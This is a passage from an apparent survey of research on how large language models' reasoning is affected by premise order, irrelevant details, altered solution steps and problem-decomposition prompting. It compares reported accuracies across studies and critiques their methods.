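Reordering the premises hurt performance much more. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) wrote logic problems with nonsense words, such as "If fum, then wozz", so that a model could not rely on knowledge of the subject. Each problem took 4 to 12 rules to solve. The model had to write out a proof, which counted as correct only if every step was valid.

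Chen and colleagues presented the same rules in different orders. The table gives accuracy on the problems that needed 12 rules.

| Model | Order used in the proof | Unrelated order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 65.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The models tended to apply the rules in the order they were listed. When the next rule did not yet apply, the models often made up the fact it required. PaLM 2-L made this error on 8.5% of problems when the rules were listed in the order the proof used them, and on 30% when that order was reversed.

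Adding ten useless rules made the problems harder still, and PaLM 2-L's accuracy with the rules in proof order fell to about 36%. Putting the useful rules together at the beginning, middle or end of the list made almost no difference. The relative order of the useful rules therefore mattered more than their position in the prompt.

Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences of 220 GSM8K problems by hand. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. These figures probably overstate the effect of a random reordering, because the researchers chose the new orders with the help of a program that tried one order after another until a model failed.

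Some of the reordered problems are also harder to read. In one, Thomas withdraws fifty $20 bills, spends half of what remains after getting home, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The text mentions only afterwards that he lost 10 bills on the way home. The loss comes before the spending, so the answer is 240, but a model subtracted the bills at the end and got 290, a mistake that a person reading quickly could easily make. Mistakes about the order of events made up 45% of GPT-4-turbo's new errors.

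Chen and colleagues argue that order affects models much more than people. They cite a 1997 study by Girotto and colleagues in which order did not significantly affect people's ability to infer Q from P and "if P, then Q", the only kind of inference in Chen and colleagues' logic problems. But the 1997 study varied whether the rule or the fact came first in a single inference. Its participants did not have to work through 12 shuffled rules, which would probably slow people down and might well lead to errors.

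### A sentence to ignore

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems, just before the question. They varied whether the sentence was on the same topic as the problem, whether it mentioned someone connected with the characters, and whether its number was similar in size to the others. They generated 58,052 versions and tested a sample of 4,000.

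In one problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that last two months each, and the model has to find what she spends in a year, which is $48. An irrelevant sentence was then added, saying that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. With that sentence included, OpenAI's Codex, given a chain-of-thought prompt, multiplied 8 by 12 and answered $96. It did not use the irrelevant number, but it no longer accounted for how long a bar lasts.

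With a chain-of-thought prompt, Codex solved 95.0% of the problems when no sentences were added. The table shows its accuracy with the added sentences. The last column gives the share of the 100 problems that it solved in every version tested.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Solved in every version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 72.4% | 6% |
| With an instruction to ignore irrelevant information | 77.8% | 15% |
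| With an irrelevant sentence in the demonstration | 76.8% | 14% |
| With both | 78.1% | 17% |
| Ordinary, majority vote over 20 answers | 88.1% | 30% |

The instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" recovered about a quarter of the 22.6 points lost. A general instruction to solve school maths problems made no significant difference by itself, so the gain came from the wording about irrelevant information.

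Performance is better than the last column suggests. Each problem had about 40 versions, and a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

The 95.0% baseline is also inflated, because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. On a broader GSM8K set, the same prompt scored 60.3%. Codex had presumably only just solved some of the chosen problems, so almost any change to the text could have led it to a wrong answer.

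Comparing types of added sentence avoids this difficulty because the underlying problems are the same. Codex scored 80.7% when the added sentence was off topic, such as one about somebody's shoe size, and 63.1% when it was on topic. The sentence's content therefore mattered, as well as its presence.

More demonstrations did not reliably help. Using four instead of one raised accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 60.3% to 66.3%. But on the longer problems with an irrelevant sentence, when the prompt included an instruction to ignore it, accuracy fell from 76.0% with one demonstration to 70.6% with four.

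Training can also reduce distraction. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built synthetic problems with precisely controlled irrelevant material. This material affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors improved performance, including on problems unlike those in training. This suggests that models are distracted partly because they have had little practice at ignoring information. Ordinary school problems provide little of this practice, since nearly every number in them is needed.

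Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also significantly lowered the accuracy of some children and even adults. Without human scores on these 4,000 items, though, we can't tell whether it affected Codex more than it would affect people.

### New numbers and extra clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues used their templates mainly to change the numbers in the problems. They tested 25 models with eight chain-of-thought demonstrations, and concluded from three findings that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. A model's accuracy varied between sets of problems made from the same templates, by around 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Most models did better on the original problems than on the new versions, perhaps because the originals had leaked into their training data. Accuracy also fell as the problems gained clauses.

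Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov show in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that the variation is about what chance would produce. Each set had only 100 problems. If a model has probability p of solving each one independently, its score has a standard deviation of √(100p(1 − p)) points. Llama 3 8B solved 74% of the originals, which gives a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so about 95% of sets should score between 65% and 83%. Its actual scores ranged from about 69% to 81%, which occasional mistakes can explain without any special fragility.

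Scores may also have fallen from the original problems to the new ones because the new numbers were larger. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print as an example, the total number of toys is 62 in the original but between 100 and 500 in the new versions. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in that problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original and 82.1% of the time with the larger ones. That gap of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall fall of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated gap was less than 1 point.

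Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers were larger across the whole dataset. They then retested 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only 8 showed a significant change in accuracy, and in 4 of those the change was no longer significant after accounting for the size of the numbers.

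This weakens the original claim but does not refute it. If the new versions made no difference, about one model in 20 would show a significant change by chance, and eight did. The comparison also uses only 100 original problems, so it could easily miss a real loss of a few points. However, all the models were tested on the same 100 problems, so their results are not independent.

The remaining losses had more than one cause. Długosz and colleagues tested the eight affected models with four other prompt formats, and five of the models no longer showed a significant loss with any of the four. Microsoft's Phi-2 still did worse on the new problems when it wrote its steps in ordinary language, but not when it wrote a Python program for a computer to run, which suggests weak arithmetic. Google's Gemma 2B did better when the format made it list the known quantities first, perhaps because it had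 trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. Llama 3 8B often gave no answer with the ordinary-language formats, so for this model the format itself was an obstacle.

The evidence from extra clauses is harder to interpret. In one problem, the solver must find the cost of a 60-minute phone call. In the simplest version, every minute costs $0.60, so one multiplication gives $36. In the standard version, the price drops to $0.50 after 10 minutes, so the solver has to price the two parts separately and add them to get $31. The hardest version adds another price drop after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, making the answer $18.

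Accuracy fell with each added clause, and Mirzadeh and colleagues thought it significant that the drops grew larger while the number of steps rose steadily. But they acknowledge in a footnote that a clause does not always add exactly one step. The first added clause in the phone problem adds three calculations. A person would also find the $18 version harder than the $36 one, so the decline alone is weak evidence about whether a model reasons.

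### The small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues' best-known result comes from GSM-NoOp, a set of math problems that each contain a detail irrelevant to the answer. In a problem that asks for the total number of kiwis picked, both Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini subtracted five kiwis described as small and answered 185 instead of 190. Across the full set, Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65 points. The accuracy of o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, also fell substantially, so training to write long chains of thought did not prevent the drop.

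Demonstrations did not help much either. One prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant detail. Another contained eight different problems whose solutions correctly ignored such a detail. Llama 3 8B did no better with the second prompt, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Shi and colleagues had found a modest gain from a similar demonstration, but their added sentences were often easier to recognise as irrelevant.

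Researchers dispute whether the details really are irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original problems had not been released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 945 questions. With all 945 included, accuracy fell by nearly as much as in the original study, where GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%.

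GPT-5.5 then checked each detail and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. On those, the three models lost 0 to 2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. One rejected detail was that three of a basketball player's baskets had been reclassified as two-pointers, which could well change the total. One accepted detail was a discount for buying at least 50 items, in a question about a smaller purchase.

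The same version of GPT-4o that had lost 32 points in 2024 no longer showed a loss either, so better models cannot be the main explanation. The choice of items made the difference. The result is evidence that Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 can ignore a plainly irrelevant detail, but not that they are better at this than GPT-4o was.

However, the filter may have made the models look better than they are. If language models share a tendency to treat stray details as meaningful, a model acting as the judge will label the items that reveal this tendency as ambiguous, and the filter will remove them. When Opus 4.6 judged the items instead, it kept 36% of them rather than 12%, and the two judges agreed only weakly. The losses on its selection were still indistinguishable from zero, which is reassuring, but Opus 4.6 was not an independent judge because it had also written the details.

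*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* argues that subtracting the smaller kiwis is a reasonable guess, because otherwise there would be no reason to mention them. School problems usually do work that way, but this question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and the small ones still count. Giving the problem to a few hundred people would show how many subtract them and answer 185.

### Errors in a half-finished solution

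Aravindan and Kejriwal put the faults in the solution instead of the question. They gave 13 models a GSM8K problem with the first few steps of its solution and asked them to finish it. The steps were either correct or altered in one of five ways, with 100 problems for each:

- **Arithmetic error.** One result is wrong, as in 42 + 14 = 54.
- **Unit conversion.** A result appears in another unit, such as seconds instead of minutes.
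- **False claim.** After a correct sum, the text adds that the problem's author thinks the result is something else.
- **Skipped steps.** The text breaks off early with "Therefore, the answer is:".
- **Extra steps.** Irrelevant remarks appear between the correct steps.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the models and for the average of all 13.

| Alteration | Ministral 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
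|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | −58 | −56 | −35 | −25 | −7 | +1 | −18 |
| Unit conversion | −33 | −11 | −7 | −20 | −8 | −2 | −9 |
| False claim | −7 | −7 | −17 | +2 | 0 | +1 | −3 |
| Skipped steps | −15 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Extra steps | −6 | +2 | 0 | −4 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Arithmetic errors were by far the most harmful to small models, while the largest models lost at most 8 points. With 100 problems, a change of a few points reflects only a few answers. The paper's markers of statistical significance help little, because a 35-point loss has no marker and a 6-point loss has the strongest one.

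Unit conversion had a smaller effect on average, but the effect did not shrink as clearly in larger models, and GPT-5.2 lost 8 points. Part of the effect may come from how answers were marked. Some questions ask how long something takes without specifying a unit, so 9,600 seconds is as correct as 160 minutes, but only 160 is marked correct. Aravindan and Kejriwal therefore advise caution about these results. Other cases are real errors, as when GPT-4o mini answered 9,600 to a question that asked for minutes.

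The small effect measured for extra steps may also be an underestimate. In the paper's example, the altered text includes the whole solution and the final answer, that Rachel is 19, so the model only has to copy it. The unaltered solutions in this part of the test also seem to have revealed more of the answer, since Ministral 3B finished 99% of them correctly, compared with 78–86% in the other four parts.

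The arithmetic errors come closest to testing whether a model's answer depends on the steps before it. Given a step that gave Mark 54 buttons instead of 56, GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27. This wrong answer follows correctly from the false step, so the model was using the number in the text. Given a similar error, Gemini 3 Flash labelled it a typo, recalculated and got the right answer.

An unchanged answer could therefore mean either that the model ignored the steps or that it read them closely enough to find the mistake. The steps also came from the dataset, and a model might treat them differently from steps it wrote itself.

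## Comparisons of ways to decompose a problem

An early mistake in a chain of thought can carry through to the answer, and a long problem leaves more room for such mistakes. Several prompting methods are designed to limit this risk by controlling how the model splits up the problem. They differ in who chooses the parts and in how much earlier text the model can see while it works on each part.

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) uses the question of which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity comes from. Answering it requires two facts: a company called Mack Rides made the roller coaster, and Mack Rides is German. The table shows how six methods would handle the question.

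| Method | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model names the company and then the country in one continuous reply. |
| Plan-and-solve | A trigger phrase asks the model to write a plan and then carry it out, still in one reply. |
| Self-ask | The model writes a follow-up question ("Which company made Lost Gravity?"), answers it, and goes on to the next, all in one reply. |
| Least-to-most | A first prompt produces a list of subquestions. The model then answers them in order, with the earlier questions and answers in view. The original question comes last. |
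| Decomposed prompting | A controlling prompt produces one subquestion at a time and sends it to a handler, which is a separate prompt or a program such as a search engine. The answer goes back to the controlling prompt. |
| Factored decomposition | The model lists subquestions and answers each in a fresh prompt, without the original question. A final prompt puts the answers together. |

Splitting a question can help because models sometimes fail to combine two facts they can produce separately. Press and colleagues reported this in GPT-3 in 2022. They used the term "compositionality gap" for the share of cases in which a model gets each part right but the whole wrong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found the gap in newer models too, including Llama 3.

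### Adding one letter at a time

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) compared chain-of-thought with least-to-most prompting on joining the last letters of the words in a list. Both methods used the same two lists as solved examples, "think, machine" and "think, machine, learning".

Suppose the new list is "think, machine, learning, reasoning". With chain of thought, the model finds the letters k, e, g and g, then joins all four at once to get "kegg". With least-to-most, a separate prompt first turns the list into a series of growing lists, and the model solves them in order:

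1. "think, machine" gives "ke".
2. "think, machine, learning" adds "g" to "ke", which gives "keg".
3. "think, machine, learning, reasoning" adds "g" to "keg", which gives "kegg".

A list of twelve words needs more steps, but each step still adds one letter to an existing answer, as in the second demonstration. With chain of thought, the final step grows with the list, so the model has to join twelve letters after seeing demonstrations that join two and three.

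The table gives the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex on 500 lists of each length. With a direct prompt, it solved none of them.

| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

With each extra word, least-to-most prompting lost about 3% of its remaining accuracy and chain of thought lost about 11%. A fixed risk of error per word would produce roughly these declines, so least-to-most seems to have made mistakes rarer without eliminating them. Codex almost always found the right last letters. Most of its errors came from dropping or repeating a letter when joining them. For example, it added "w" to "dte" and got "dte".

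The longer prompt in least-to-most explains little of its advantage. With eight demonstrations instead of two, chain of thought solved only 38.4% of the twelve-word lists.

### Why the advantage depends on the task

The largest gain came on SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands into sequences of moves. The command "look around right thrice" stands for 24 moves, because "look right" means turning right and looking, "around" repeats that four times, and "thrice" repeats the result three times. The least-to-most prompts included eight examples of splitting a command into shorter ones and 14 of translating commands into moves. The chain-of-thought prompt had the same 14 translation examples but none of splitting.

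On commands with longer answers than those in SCAN's training set, Codex scored 16.7% with direct prompting, 16.2% with chain of thought and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. The translation examples alone were evidently not enough. Codex also needed examples of how to split a command, or a process for working through the parts in order, and least-to-most prompting provided both.

On GSM8K, the overall gain shrank to 1.52 percentage points, with 60.87% for chain of thought and 62.39% for least-to-most. Both prompts used one demonstration, a two-step word problem. The least-to-most version added a list of subquestions before the solution. The model wrote its subquestions and answers in a single reply, so the comparison did not test the full two-stage method.

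| Steps in the expected solution | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| 4 | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| 5 or more | 39.1% | 45.2% |

The 6-point gain on the longest problems fits the method's purpose. But trigger phrases with similar meanings can differ by 6 to 8 points, so comparing one pair of prompts gives only weak evidence.

A simple rule is enough to decompose last-letter tasks and SCAN commands correctly. Word problems have no such rule, and deciding what to work out first is often the hard part. Zhou and colleagues report that Codex could solve nearly all the GSM8K problems that least-to-most prompting had failed to solve once a person had written the decomposition. An ordinary chain of thought also breaks a word problem into separate calculations, so an explicit list of subproblems can add less.

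*Reason from Future* (2025), which proposes a rival method, points to another weakness. Least-to-most prompting fixes its list of subproblems before solving any of them, so the list may be wrong or incomplete, and the model can't revise it using what it learns along the way.

Results on DROP, a set of questions about numbers in a passage, support the explanation that least-to-most prompting helps when problems are easy to split. It raised accuracy from 59.6% to 73.4% on passages about football and from 74.8% to 82.5% on the rest. Zhou and colleagues think the gains probably came because most DROP questions are trivial to split.

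### Phrases that need their context

Least-to-most also assumes that the model can solve each part without seeing the rest of the problem. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) found in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* that this assumption fails on CFQ, a test in which the model translates English questions into database queries. In SCAN, "walk twice" always means the same moves, but in CFQ, "art director" may have to be translated as a relation between a person and a film, or as a person's job, depending on the rest of the question. CFQ also has more than 50 types and relations, too many to explain in one prompt.

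Drozdov and colleagues therefore had the model analyse the grammar of each question first. A program then selected 4 to 35 demonstrations to match the question's parts, and the model translated a series of complete but simpler questions before the original one. This method scored 95.0% on CFQ, compared with 90.9% for the best earlier system, which needed the whole training set.

On a sample of 500 questions, the decomposition method scored 94.4%, chain of thought 87.2% and direct prompting 80.8%. The decomposition method also used demonstrations selected by grammatical structure, while those in the chain-of-thought prompt were selected by shared words, so better demonstrations could account for part of the 7-point gap.

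### The same procedure in one prompt or several

Khot and colleagues ran a more direct test of whether separate prompts help. Their task was to join the letters at a given position in each word, so that position 4 of "Herbert Alexander Simon" gives "b x o". Because text-davinci-002 struggled to pick out a letter by position, they wrote one handler that lists a word's letters with their numbers and another that selects from the list. As a control, they wrote the whole procedure as a single chain of thought.

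The separate handlers beat both the single chain and a least-to-most prompt with the same detailed steps. They stayed close to 100% on lists longer than those in the demonstrations, while the single chains did noticeably worse. The control contained the same procedure, so the procedure's content cannot explain the difference. Each handler had room for demonstrations of one small skill and handled only that part of the problem.

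However, ordinary software passed answers from one prompt to the next and repeated a step for every word, so the model did not have to keep track of its place.

Khot and colleagues got another gain by changing how answers are extracted for scoring. They replaced a rule that looked for the words "answer is" with a handler that reads the finished chain of thought and extracts the answer. Accuracy rose from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K and from 78% to 95% on MultiArith.

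Plan-and-solve prompting instead keeps the plan and the solution in one reply. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced "Let's think step by step" with a request to "devise a plan" and then "carry out the plan". Their longer version also told the model to extract the relevant variables and to calculate intermediate results carefully. The table gives results for text-davinci-003 without demonstrations.

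| Trigger phrase | GSM8K | Average of six maths sets |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 56.4% | 70.4% |
| Plan, then solve | 58.2% | 72.9% |
| Longer version | 59.3% | 76.7% |

Asking for a plan added 2.5 points on average, and the extra instructions added 3.8. On the last-letter task, the longer prompt raised accuracy from 64.8% to 75.2%, but Wang and colleagues did not report the shorter prompt's accuracy on that task, so the gain may not come from the plan.

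Their error analysis suggests why a plan did little for GSM8K. The original trigger phrase led to wrong answers on 46 of 100 problems. The model misunderstood 27 of these problems, left out a step in 12 and miscalculated in 7. A plan mainly guards against missing steps. Sprague and colleagues also found that most of the benefit of written steps in maths comes from carrying out a plan, and little from having one.

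### Subquestions answered in isolation

Decomposition can also be used to make a model's written steps more faithful, meaning that they better reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model related to Claude 1.3. The middle column of the table is a method much like self-ask, in which the model writes and answers all its subquestions in one reply.

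| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one reply | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Effect of adding mistakes to the steps | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Effect of cutting the steps short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The second and third rows measure how much the final answer depends on the steps, and higher scores mean more dependence. A biased prompt pushes the model towards a particular answer, for example by including the user's own guess.

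Factored decomposition did best on all three measures of faithfulness but was less accurate than chain of thought. Direct prompting with demonstrations scored 79.7%, and factored decomposition kept only a third of chain of thought's gain over that score. It resisted bias because the prompts for the subquestions usually leave out whatever was biasing the original question. Writing the reasoning as subquestions was not enough to produce this resistance, since the one-reply method did that and lost more accuracy to bias than chain of thought did.

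The effect of added mistakes is harder to interpret because a model that corrects a mistake also keeps its original answer. A higher score could therefore partly reflect worse error-checking.

Handling the parts of a problem separately does less harm when the parts are independent. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *An Examination on the Effectiveness of Divide-and-Conquer Prompting in Large Language Models*, studied a method that splits the input into pieces, handles each one separately and merges the results. They expect it to help when a task is too hard to answer directly and contains many parts that do not depend on one another. Multiplying long numbers meets both conditions, and the method beat least-to-most and chain-of-thought prompting on that task. It brought no clear gain on adding long numbers, which is not too hard to answer directly.

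Their argument is that the model has less text to read when it answers each part of a task in a separate reply. Suppose a task has ten independent parts, each needing 100 tokens of output. In one long reply, an average token comes after about 500 earlier tokens of output, most of them about other parts. In ten separate replies, it comes after about 50. Chain of thought can in principle solve any problem that separate replies can, so the advantage of separate replies is that the model avoids distraction and mistakes carried over from earlier parts.

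Zhang and colleagues also had models check summaries for claims that the source did not support. Divide-and-conquer checked one sentence at a time.

| Method | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-3.5: faulty summaries caught | GPT-4: accuracy | GPT-4: faulty summaries caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 64.3% | 31.5% | 76.1% | 58.7% |
| Least-to-most | 64.9% | 45.4% | 77.1% | 60.4% |
| Divide-and-conquer | 75.6% | 72.0% | 79.0% | 70.0% |

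Checking each sentence gives the model more chances to flag a problem, including one that isn't there. With GPT-3.5, 91% of the flags were correct under chain of thought and 77% under divide-and-conquer. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model flagging problems more readily, and a differently worded single prompt might have had the same effect.

### Stacking blocks

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) provides the main evidence against the idea that demonstrations teach a general procedure. It uses Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another. The simple strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up always works. Software counted a plan as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal.

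Stechly and colleagues wrote prompts that ranged from general to highly specific. The most general was "Let's think step by step". The next gave solved problems and explained why each move was legal, an explanation that would apply to any planning puzzle of this type. A third gave the same solved problems but explained the Blocksworld strategy. The "stacking" prompt covered only problems in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack. An even narrower version of it always stacked the blocks in alphabetical order.

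They first tested each prompt on the whole range of problems its procedure could solve. Only the narrowest prompts brought a meaningful improvement, and accuracy fell quickly as the number of blocks grew. They then tested the prompts on a common set of 261 stacking problems with goals of 3 to 20 blocks, although the stacking demonstrations had only two or three blocks.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
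|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Solved general problems, no explanation | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Solved general problems, why each move is legal | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Solved general problems, Blocksworld strategy | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Solved stacking problems, no explanation | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Solved stacking problems, stacking procedure | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

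In Stechly and colleagues' results, the general Blocksworld strategy kept 86% of the stacking prompt's gain on GPT-4 and did better than the stacking prompt on Claude 3 Opus. These results do not support their statement that only the most specific prompt came close to keeping the improvement.

The two explanations of the general problems can also be compared directly, because their demonstrations solve the same problems. GPT-4 scored 6.9% when the demonstrations explained why the moves were legal and 51.3% when they explained the strategy. The models were using the content of the steps, as the teaching account predicts. But the strategy helped much less on general Blocksworld problems, where the model also had to take stacks apart, so what it learned was limited.

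### Long problems and small slips

Under every prompt, accuracy fell as the stacks got taller, which Stechly and colleagues take as a sign of pattern matching. But a model that uses the right procedure and sometimes makes mistakes will also do worse on longer problems. A stack of 20 blocks takes 38 moves, so a model that makes each move correctly 98% of the time will complete 46% of such plans.

Stechly and colleagues tested this alternative with nested sums in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 such calculations are possible, and GPT-4-Turbo got all of them right when given them one at a time. It still failed on long expressions, so they ruled out accumulated errors as the cause. However, solving a long expression also requires finding the innermost bracket and copying everything else correctly, which the test did not cover. Most of Codex's mistakes with least-to-most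 prompting were of that kind.

They also extended two of the tasks from the 2022 papers to longer problems. On coin flips, using demonstrations from Wei and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes with up to four flips, and its accuracy stayed above 90% until 31 flips. Stechly and colleagues consider the task too easy for this result to matter much, since it requires little more than counting, but performance did carry over to problems several times longer.

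The last-letter results fit the view of Stechly and colleagues better. On lists of 1 to 20 words, GPT-4-Turbo scored 10.0% with a direct prompt, 52.5% with the trigger phrase and 51.1% with worked demonstrations, so the demonstrations added nothing to a bare request for steps. When the task was to join the last vowels instead, accuracy with demonstrations was 27.0%. On long lists, written steps often led to an answer with the right letters in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues see this as a change of style rather than a learned procedure, though a model that had learned the procedure but made copying errors could produce the same output.

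### Who supplies the procedure

In the most successful decomposition prompts, a person had already worked out how to solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues describe their two last-letter demonstrations as a base case and a recursive step, which together make a complete algorithm. They also wrote their SCAN translations to cover the meaning of every command. Khot and colleagues wrote both the handlers and examples of the order in which to use them.

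When the model had to find the parts itself, the gains were much smaller. Least-to-most prompting added 1.5 points on GSM8K, and the short plan-and-solve phrase added 1.8. In Blocksworld, "Let's think step by step" added at most 2 points, while a written strategy added 18 to 47. A prompt that spells out a procedure is hardly eliciting it, so these results favour the teaching account for unfamiliar puzzles, even if elicitation explains school maths better.

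The model still has to carry out the procedure, and applying a rule to twelve words after seeing it applied to three takes more than copying. Codex did it correctly 74% of the time. Stechly and colleagues tested only hand-written chains of thought, so it is still unknown whether least-to-most prompting would have slowed the decline on tall stacks. Models trained from scratch on synthetic tasks allow a cleaner test of generalisation to longer problems, because the researcher knows which lengths were in the training data.

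### Prescribed plans for current models

The early papers cannot show which method is best because they used different models and questions. *ReasonLab* (2026) covers eight techniques, including plan-and-solve, and bases its main comparison on the models and datasets common to all eight. Otherwise, a technique that researchers had mostly tried on strong models would look better than it was.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a matched comparison of three prompting methods on nine models, using 1,433 questions that each need several facts. The model either answered directly, received the whole decomposition and answered all the subquestions in one reply, or received one subquestion at a time without seeing the original question. The researchers checked every decomposition by hand, so a bad one could not cause the errors. The table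 gives averages for six of the models, weighting the six datasets equally.

| Model | Direct accuracy | Change with whole plan | Change with one subquestion at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | +10.7 | +14.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.3% | +11.9 | +9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

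A correct plan greatly improved the smaller models' performance but barely helped GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have already internalised the necessary reasoning. Scores near the maximum cannot fully explain the small gains, because GPT-5.1 scored only 53.9% on the hardest dataset. Its errors there may come mostly from missing factual knowledge, which a plan cannot supply.

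The direct prompt was also a different baseline for different models, because GPT-5.1 ran with its own reasoning set to medium effort and could plan before answering even when the prompt asked for an immediate answer. The whole-plan prompt also included solved examples that the direct prompt lacked, so some of the smaller models' gains may come from those examples or from writing any steps at all. An ordinary chain-of-thought prompt would have helped separate these effects.

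Hiding the original question from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered their scores by 3 to 4 points, while showing them the whole plan made little difference. Factored decomposition had a similar drawback in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' study. A subquestion such as where a certain person was born may be ambiguous by itself, and a model that cannot see the original question is unlikely to notice that an earlier answer was wrong.

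Decomposition was still useful for checking these models' direct answers, because a direct answer was much more likely to be wrong when it disagreed with the decomposed one. Madhwal and colleagues had the model reply "I don't know" whenever the two disagreed, which detected errors better than the standard methods they compared it with.

A current model may also not follow the steps that a prompt prescribes. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a string contained more ones than zeros. With internal reasoning off, it tried to give the total directly, even when instructed to count the ones individually. With internal reasoning on, the length of its reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the string, which suggests that it was counting one by one. The model apparently had a workable procedure that the written instruction did not elicit.

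Prescribed steps can still help a smaller reasoning model. In one selected example from *D-CORE* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 1,616 tokens of reasoning on a request that involved several software tools. After the researchers split the request into three subtasks, the model used 799 tokens in total and got the right answer. The paper says that this approach does not always work.

An example from Blocksworld suggests that models have become better at finding a procedure for themselves. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) includes a summary of a Gemini model's reasoning about a problem with dozens of blocks. Without a worked strategy to copy, the model identified the seven blocks on top of the one it needed and planned to clear them in order. Stechly and colleagues had to write much of this procedure into their prompts in 2024. The paper suggests that the model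 drew on prior knowledge of Blocksworld, so it may have learned the strategy from its training data rather than worked it out afresh.

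## Links between training data and prompt success

Some prompts may work better because the model's training text contained more text like them. To test this, a researcher takes a model whose training text is public, counts how often a number, phrasing or task from the prompt occurs there, and checks whether accuracy rises with the count. If the training text isn't public, another large collection of web text can be used to estimate the count. Because the researcher doesn't vary the training text, a correlation could have another cause, such as common tasks also being easier.

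### Common and rare numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often numbers appear in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of text, and tested three models trained on it. They asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with a first number below 100. They then ranked the first numbers by frequency and calculated the gap in accuracy between the most common tenth and the rarest tenth. For time conversions, they counted how often the number appears near the unit. The table gives average accuracy and this gap for GPT-J-6B, the largest of the three models.

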